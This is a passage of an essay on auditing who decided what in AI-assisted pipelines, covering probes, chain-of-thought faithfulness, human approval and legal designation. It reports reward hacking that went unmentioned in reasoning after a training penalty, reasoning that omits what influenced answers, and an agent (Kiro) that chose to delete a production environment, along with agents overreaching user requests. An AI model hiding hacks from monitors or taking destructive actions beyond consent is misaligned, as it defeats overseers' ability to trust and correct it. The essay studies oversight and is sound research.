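The answer was hardest to read in advance where reasoning improved the answers most. Mendi and Bent's task fits this pattern, because without reasoning the untrained Qwen3-8B chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. By contrast, it is often obvious whether a request matches an available tool.

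That is a problem for the tool-choice result, since a probe might detect that a suitable tool exists and not that the model has chosen to use it. Unlike Mendi and Bent's, Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results include no comparison with a classifier that reads only the text. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar distinction, between needing a tool and calling it. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it, then checked whether the model called the tool. Need and action did not match in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, depending on the model. Probes could often detect both from the activations, but in the late layers, just before the model acted, the two probes used nearly unrelated directions. Most mismatches arose between recognising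 the need and acting on it. An engineer using a single probe for "the decision" could easily confuse these two steps and misidentify which had failed.

The word "decision" can also mean two things here, either the answer the model would give without further reasoning or the point after which nothing would change its answer. When Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism task, more than half of the answers changed for every model, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. The models had a default answer before reasoning, but the reasoning could still change it, so the decision came early in the first sense and later in the second. Researchers who define the decisive step of a whole run face much the same choice of definition.

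A convincing test would use one model and one type of probe on easy and hard versions of the same task. It would compare the probe with a text-only classifier and with a probe for what the model is about to write. Researchers would need to steer the model only before the reasoning starts, so that any effect on the choice could not come from steering the reasoning itself. They could also restart the model many times from different points in its reasoning and record how often each choice followed. Getting the same choice every time from the prompt alone would not show that the model decided before reasoning, because a model that always gets a sum right may still need to work it out. None of the five studies combines all of these methods.

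Even a well-validated probe would give an auditor more information about how a model usually behaves than about one disputed run. The probe also needs a specific choice to predict. In the insurance claim, someone could train a probe to predict whether a summary will include the date, but only after learning that the date mattered. If the probe gave a low probability of inclusion before the summary began, the auditor would know that the omission was already likely, but not why.

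### How often reasoning text leaves out what mattered

If auditors have anything from inside the step, most will have reasoning text. This text is faithful if it reports what influenced the model. To test this, researchers plant a hint in a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning reports that influence.

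Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These are mostly higher than the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025, but part of the difference may come from scoring. In related work that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

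Where the auditor looks matters even more. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A company that saves only the final answers would therefore lose most of these mentions.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for natural cases by changing details of a request and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. It found some reasoning that gave the wrong cause, and some that gave no false cause but left out an important part of the choice. In one example, the model's knowledge of a real subject overrode the user's explicit request, and nothing in the reasoning showed this. Omissions would be harder for an auditor to catch, because there is no false statement to check.

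### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can make reasoning text less informative without making the model behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).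 Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty a much more likely cause than training in general. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

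The third of the five questions, about who wrote a record and for whom, therefore also applies to reasoning text. An auditor should ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, deliberately or not, because the text of a single run would not reveal this.

### The case for monitoring it anyway

Reasoning text can be useful even if it is sometimes unfaithful, because a model that can't do a task internally has to write out the work, where a monitor can read it. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 using only Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested it on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*.

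In the simple version, the text around each question included a wrong answer as a hint. In the complex version, the model had to calculate the wrong answer from a rule. Dhoot and colleagues measured how often each model silently followed the hint, beyond how often it would have chosen that answer anyway. For GPT-5.5, this excess was 38 percentage points with simple hints and 5 with complex ones. For most models, the excess fell close to zero with complex hints. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed this in its output.

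The models also tended to mention hints they could have worked out silently. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues think the habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor, as Google's accident suggests. Models also differ in what they must write down. Most of the eleven needed written work to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. A developer can't assume a result for one model applies to its successor.

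This protection is strongest for complicated misbehaviour, such as planning to evade a security check. It does little against the error in the claim, because leaving a date out of a summary requires no calculation.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating faithfulness and monitorability as evidence for each other. It also recommends checking whether the model's reasoning helps a monitor detect problems. Suppose a monitor catches bad summaries by reading the reasoning. If a rule that searches the finished summary for a date catches just as many, the reasoning hasn't improved detection.

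### What a stated reason supports

Suppose the summarising model had written in its reasoning that it would leave out the date because the date didn't affect the claim. The auditor could conclude that the model had processed the date, which the summary alone wouldn't show. The auditor could also check the stated reason, and would find that the date did affect the claim. The stated reason would still be a good lead on why the model omitted the date, and Anthropic has used reasoning text this way when investigating its own models' behaviour. But a stated reason can justify an outcome without showing when or why it was settled, as with the jurors' accounts that Garfinkel studied.

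If the reasoning didn't mention the date at all, the auditor should be less confident that the model had considered it, but not by as much as one might expect. Take some factor that the auditor thinks is 50% likely to have influenced a model, and assume that the model never mentions a factor that didn't influence it. If it mentions real influences 69.7% of the time, Young's overall rate, then silence reduces the probability to

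(0.5 × 0.303) / (0.5 × 0.303 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

With the 39.7% rate of the model that disclosed least often, the probability falls only to 38%. With the 28.6% rate for final answers, it falls to 42%, so a letter that doesn't mention a factor is hardly evidence. These rates come from quiz questions with planted hints, and an insurer's model could be better or worse.

The auditor could test the stated reason more directly by replaying the summarising step fifty times with an added instruction that the date affects the claim and fifty times without it. If the date appeared far more often with the instruction, the stated reason would become much more believable. If the model still left the date out about as often, the auditor should look for another explanation, such as the date's position in a long file.

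## Human approval and borrowed permissions

A person performs the last step of the insurance claim, so it has no activations to probe. Many pipelines end this way or pause partway through for someone to approve an action. That person usually sees something short, such as a letter or a command, with buttons to accept or reject it. When they accept, the software records their name, the time and a word such as "approved". The log then shows a human decision, regardless of what the person read or understood.

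The letter in the claim was 320 tokens (roughly 240 words). At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the employee could have read about 48 words in 12 seconds. The summarising model received 6,200 tokens, and if most of those were the claim file, reading it would take nearly 20 minutes.

### Three arrangements that leave different records

With per-action approval, a person must agree to each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way by default, asking before it ran commands or modified files. Under this arrangement, the log contains one approval per action.

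Under supervision, the system acts unless a person intervenes. The log may contain no entry for the supervisor, so an auditor needs other evidence, such as video, to tell whether the supervisor agreed with the action or wasn't paying attention.

An agent with borrowed permissions acts through a person's account or role, and other software treats its actions as that person's. The log can then attribute an action to someone who never saw it.

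People often switch from approving each action to lending an AI their permissions without much thought. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" approves the command on screen along with an unknown number of later commands they haven't seen.

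### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, was interrupted in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

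Employees also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but the engineers involved did not need that approval.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

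These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Times reported which step selected the deletion, while Amazon explained what allowed it to go ahead. The outage would presumably not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller change or if the engineer's role had not permitted the deletion, so Kiro's choice and the engineer's permissions both count as causes under the ordinary test.

Amazon is right that a role with permission to delete an environment would also let an engineer delete it by hand. But its claim that the AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on whether an engineer would have chosen to. AWS could test this by giving Kiro and several engineers the same task on copies of the environment and counting how often each deleted it.

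Someone at AWS had earlier decided to let agents inherit their operators' full permissions. The phrase "user error" draws attention to one engineer, but Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which changes the organisation's rules. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If the engineer who starts an agent can also approve its changes, the review does not involve a second person.

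Neither account is impartial or complete. Amazon sells Kiro, and the newspaper relied on anonymous employees. Amazon's internal review of the incident might settle more, but that would also depend on its wording. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes a later Amazon document that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the company's tools, and someone who read only the final version would not know that anything had changed.

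Borrowed permissions make such disputes harder to settle from logs. As in the Horizon case, an auditor who sees only the engineer's role in the log can't tell whether the engineer typed the command, approved it or knew nothing about it. Companies can fix much of this by giving each agent its own identity and narrower permissions, and by recording whose task it is doing. But a valid permission doesn't show that the person wanted the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish between what an agent may technically do and what its user intended.

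### The Tempe crash of 2018

An older accident shows how supervision can fail even when the record is very detailed. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from sensor data and video. This table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

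| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
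| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

They had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system waited for the danger to pass or for the operator to act, but did not alert her. If its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

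The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

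The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, found this division surprising because the NTSB itself accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", ISHN reported.

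Timing alone can't justify ranking the operator first. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so would Volvo's braking. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, but its ranking depends partly on what it expected of someone in her job. A log that recorded only who was driving at the moment of impact could have made the answer look simpler than it was. It would have identified the operator, because she had switched off the automated system by taking the wheel a fiftieth of a second earlier.

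### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early coverage emphasised human error, and operators had indeed shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters.

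Elish's discussion of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, applies more directly to approval steps. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. The autopilot had behaved as its certification required, so officially only the pilots could have failed. An insurer could create the same situation by making an employee responsible for catching every error its software makes. The software would then be working as designed even when it produced a bad refusal, and each bad refusal that went out would count as the employee's failure.

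This is already a concern in medicine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who gets the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

Elish doesn't claim that people always blame the human operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could not see that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the case and identified the manufacturer's fault before the story became widely known. Experiments on blame have also had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

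The Tempe operator is a difficult case for the concept. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still possible that the operator had been looking at the system's own touchscreen. The phone records make her much harder to excuse. But she seems both to deserve some blame and to have attracted blame that belongs partly to the company. An investigator who uses the term should still establish how much control the person had, because being the last human in a sequence doesn't show that they had too little.

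### How closely people review what they approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so these rates don't show that people were careless.

A better test of human approval is whether people notice a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

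The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to promote auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The difference is too large to dismiss, but the rate for human reviewers could be quite different at an insurer.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of an insurer's draft refusals are wrong, and that employees catch 13.6% of those without rejecting any correct ones. The share of approved refusals that are wrong is then

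(0.10 × 0.864) / (0.10 × 0.864 + 0.90) ≈ 8.8%

The approval would hardly change how confident a policyholder should be in the result. Requiring a second approver, as AWS did, would help only a little at that catch rate. Even if the two reviewers worked independently, they would both miss about 75% of the errors (0.864²). In practice, the second might check less carefully because the first had already approved.

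*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

Another group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories such as spending money and deleting things. This group let through about 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. Of the group's 148 overreaching actions, 133 followed a human approval. An auditor would find both a written policy and an approval for most of these actions. Because the conditions differed in several ways, the experiment doesn't establish why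 the rules did worse.

Replacing the human reviewer with a model creates a different problem for the auditor, who must judge from the transcript whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent. The automated reviewer has to make the same judgement. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

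### Time, information and the power to refuse

One could reasonably argue that badly designed approval steps cause these failures, and that people review well when they have enough time, the right information and real power to refuse. Anthropic's data offer some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms users can judge. But users may have rejected many plans over matters of taste, so the figure doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones.

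Saving human approval for the cases that matter may also help. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets auto mode handle all his coding but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when reviewers have no real choice. They had 274 people oversee a simulated drone and choose among up to six actions in each emergency, with an AI system greying out the rest. After a crash that no available action could have prevented, participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they knew less and had less influence on the outcome. All participants could reject every option but did so in under 2% of decisions,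 probably because refusing would not have saved the drone.

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but Faas and colleagues connect these results to two conditions that philosophers commonly require for moral responsibility, understanding the situation and being able to affect it. An approval button alone satisfies neither condition. Participants with one option also made the most accurate choices, so giving people more control can make a system's results worse.

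The reply is therefore plausible, but expensive to put into practice. If reading each claim file takes 20 minutes, one employee can review about 24 claims in an eight-hour day. An insurer that expects hundreds of approvals a day from each employee has in effect decided that employees won't read the files. The replay calculation gave the employee a two-thirds Shapley share on the assumption that a careful reading was possible, and only evidence about the working conditions could show whether it was.

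To show that an approval was a real check, the insurer's record would need to contain the following.

| What the auditor needs to know | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Did the reviewer have time? | When they opened and closed the case, how many others were waiting, and any targets for speed |
| Did they have the information? | The exact screen they saw, which files they opened, and which were available but unopened |
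| Could they refuse? | The options on the screen, who could overrule them, and what happened after earlier refusals |
| What did they approve? | The particular action or class of actions, any conditions, and when the approval expired |
| Who acted? | Separate identities for the person and the agent, the permissions of each, and who granted them |
| Did the approval come in time? | The times of the approval and the action, and whether anyone could still reverse it |
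| Do reviewers catch errors? | Results from planted errors, with the workload at the time |

Some of these details are also relevant to legal tests of whether a person's involvement was meaningful. They would let an auditor distinguish an employee who ignored an available file from one who never had access to it, even though an ordinary log would show "approved" for both.

Recording how long employees read can also change how they work. If they know the insurer measures it, they may leave a file open while doing something else, and the recorded time will look like a careful review. The insurer could get a measure that is harder to fake by mixing refusals it knows are wrong into the queue, making sure that none reaches a policyholder. If employees approved all of 20 such refusals, the insurer could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 14% of similar errors. It would have to run the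 test during an ordinary busy week, because employees would probably do much better with a quiet afternoon and twenty minutes per file.

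## Laws that say which step counts as the decision

Legislators and judges sometimes specify which step counts as the decision, because a legal right or duty depends on it. They have done this for credit scoring, securities trading and hiring. Only the credit scoring rule could apply directly to the invented insurance claim, but the reasoning behind the other two is easy to apply to it.

### When a credit score is the decision

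SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but declined to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

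The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most people would say the decision here was the bank's refusal. If so, the bank could perhaps avoid Article 22 by having an employee look at each application.

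The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its wording covers any act that significantly affects someone, which is broad enough to include a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. The German court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affects the applicant.

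Because the court looked for automation at the scoring step, it didn't matter whether a person at the bank was involved later.

The court also reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to follow the rules on automated decisions, and OQ could not demand that it explain the logic behind the score. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have that information. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and chose the reading of "decision" that closed it.

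This kind of scoring is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must comply, not just the lender. According to Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

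The CJEU applied the ruling in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how much a change in the personal data would have changed the result.

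That kind of explanation could mislead the policyholder in the insurance claim. If the insurer explained only the effect of restoring the missing date, it would truthfully report that the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.66 and the claim would still fail. The policyholder might then conclude that the omission didn't matter.

Suppose an outside company runs the scoring model. Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether the score is the decision then depends on how strongly the insurer relies on it. If employees overturn 2 of every 1,000 refusals that the model recommends, the score is probably the decision. If they overturn 300, the approval is a stronger candidate. The record of this refusal, including the 12-second approval, would be the same in both cases, so an auditor would need to know what happened to many other claims to locate the legal decision.

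If the insurer runs the model itself, the argument from the gap is weaker, because one company holds both the score and the explanation. The insurer would say the refusal was not solely automated because the employee approved it. The policyholder could reply that the score had determined the outcome in practice. I think that is a good reply, but the CJEU case involved a separate scoring company, and the court stressed that there were three parties.

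### Naming a trader or an algorithm

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires investment firms to name whoever made each trading decision in their transaction reports. It separates the choice of what to trade from the choice of how to carry out the trade.

| Field in the report | Whom the firm identifies | What happens when several take part |
|---|---|---|
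| 57, under Article 8 | The person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell a particular instrument | If several people decided, the firm names the one with primary responsibility |
| 59, under Article 9 | The person or algorithm that determined how to execute the trade, such as which exchange to use | The firm names the person or algorithm with primary responsibility |

In both cases, the firm must choose by criteria it set beforehand, so it can't pick a name after seeing whether the trade lost money. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces Article 8 in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Field 57 applies only when the firm trades for itself or when a client has given it discretion to choose investments. If a client orders a particular purchase, the firm names nobody in that field.

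An algorithm must have a designation that is unique to its code or trading strategy, used consistently, and never reassigned. An investigator could therefore use it to tell years later which algorithm the firm held responsible, but not who wrote the algorithm or chose its settings.

Article 8's rule for shared decisions covers only people, whereas Article 9 explicitly covers combinations of people and algorithms. Under Article 8, if a trader buys shares because a model recommended them, the firm still has to enter either the trader or the model in field 57, but the rule doesn't specify how to choose. Such decisions are presumably much more common now than when the Commission wrote the regulation.

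In July 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026), which recommends simplifying and combining reporting duties under separate laws. Firms would report each transaction once, under a system that could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. A-Team Insight's *Report Once* lists relief from "selected low-value fields" among the nearer-term proposals. The next steps depend on legislation still under negotiation (CMS, *ESMA*, 2026).

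Suppose an insurance regulator copied these rules and required a name for every refusal. The insurer could adopt the criterion "whoever gives final approval", which would make the employee responsible every time. It could also adopt "whatever determines the outcome in most cases" and enter the scoring model. Both criteria are clear, and the insurer could write either one before the claim arrived. Neither identifies the manager who set the threshold at 0.60, so the insurer would name that manager only if it chose to write a different criterion.

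The scoring model's designation would help an auditor find the version that ran. It wouldn't help with the superseded clause, because the model's code stays the same when somebody forgets to update the policy database.

This rule seems to assign responsibility more openly than many inquiries do. The firm names a person with "primary responsibility" but doesn't have to show that this person contributed most. The danger is that people who read the report later will treat the name as a finding about cause.

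### A vendor sued over its customers' rejections

In the United States, a court is considering whether a software company can be liable for screening it performs for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

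Federal discrimination law applies to employers, which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

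Timing was part of the evidence that software had made the choices. Mobley said he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. At this stage, the court only had to decide whether his allegations were plausible, and it did not find that Workday had discriminated.

Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers would lack the intent needed for intentional discrimination, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable. She called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". The CJEU had used much the same argument seven months earlier. In both cases, the way a firm had divided up its work could have left a person with nobody to hold to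 account, and the court read the law to prevent that.

The theory does not cover every vendor whose software an employer uses in hiring. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filters out those over forty, the spreadsheet company is not an agent, because its product takes no part in determining whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider that delivers a rejection.

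Workday later argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, since its software can't reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin replied that taking part in the decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. One Workday feature rates how well an applicant's skills match a job, and an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left open whether the same was true of everyone rated below "strong".

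In the 2025 order, the court also didn't have to identify the step that caused each rejection, because the alleged injury is that applicants over forty had to compete "on unequal footing". They can seek a court order stopping the practice without proving that they would otherwise have got the job, although their qualifications could matter if they want damages.

This reasoning would help the policyholder where the ordinary test of causation fails. Either error alone was enough for a refusal, so the supplier of either component could say that its own error made no difference. But each error made the score worse, so a policyholder who only had to show an unfair assessment could complain about both. To recover the money, they would still need to show that the claim should have succeeded, which means assessing it with both errors corrected.

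The agency theory is less helpful for choosing which supplier to sue. If a different company supplied each component of the pipeline, the scoring company would be the best candidate for an agent, because assessing claims is a traditional function of an insurer. The letter-writing model is closer to the email program. The search tool and the summarising model are harder to classify, since they supply information and don't recommend refusals. Under this theory, the clearest candidate for liability would therefore be the supplier of a component that worked correctly on what it received, while the suppliers of the two components that made errors might not be liable.

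### Where the Workday case stands

The case against Workday has grown since 2024. In June 2026, Judge Lin ruled that claims under California law could proceed and that Workday's liability under that law does not depend on first establishing its customers' liability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal midway through the case on whether the age discrimination law allows this kind of claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

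On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to bar the plaintiffs from suing on behalf of nationwide classes and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argued that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so any agency relationship would have to be judged job by job. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

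Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever software the employer used. It would be better to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the features. Workday's stronger argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not include it.

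The evidence is divided between companies, which adds to the difficulty. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The agency theory may settle who has to answer the claim, but the plaintiffs still need data that Workday and some of its customers each say should come from the other.

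### Should the vendor's status depend on its customers?

Chang (2026) defends the agency theory in *Algorithm as Agent* and proposes "decisional weight" as the test. A vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, because a recommendation then carries the same weight as an automatic rejection, but generally not if recruiters treat the recommendation as one input among several. This test is close to the CJEU's test of whether a lender draws strongly on a score.

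The test matches how decisions work in practice better than a rule based only on the last human involved. But a vendor could be an agent for one customer and not for another that uses the same software, depending on how carefully each customer's recruiters read applications. That gives some support to Workday's argument that a court must examine each job separately. Judge Lin has so far taken a broader approach. In her 2025 order, she treated whether the system disadvantages older applicants as a question common to the group, however much weight particular employers give its recommendations.

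Under California's October 2025 regulations, anyone who performs one of an employer's traditional functions on its behalf counts as its agent, even if they use an automated decision system to do it. This test depends on the function, not on how often people override the software, so it is easier for a vendor to apply in advance. It also makes the vendor answerable even when recruiters made up their own minds, although a plaintiff would still have to prove unlawful discrimination.

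### What designation gains and costs

The main advantage of designating a decision-maker is that a person can complain to someone without first working out which step caused the error. In the insurance claim, the suppliers of the summary and the clause can each blame the other's error, and the employee can blame the score. If a rule makes the insurer or the scoring company answerable, this argument no longer blocks the complaint. That company's engineers can still investigate the cause, and the rule gives them a reason to do so.

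Designation can be unfair when the named party has little control. SCHUFA doesn't set a bank's cut-off for granting loans, yet its scoring can count as a prohibited decision if banks rely heavily on it. In the insurance claim, a scoring company that never saw the file could not have noticed the missing date. It could partly protect itself by requiring the insurer to report how often employees overturn its scores, but a small supplier may not have the bargaining power to insist. Chang answers that vendors and customers can use indemnity clauses to decide who finally pays, so the party a court holds liable may not bear the cost. This works if both are solvent and the contract anticipated the problem.

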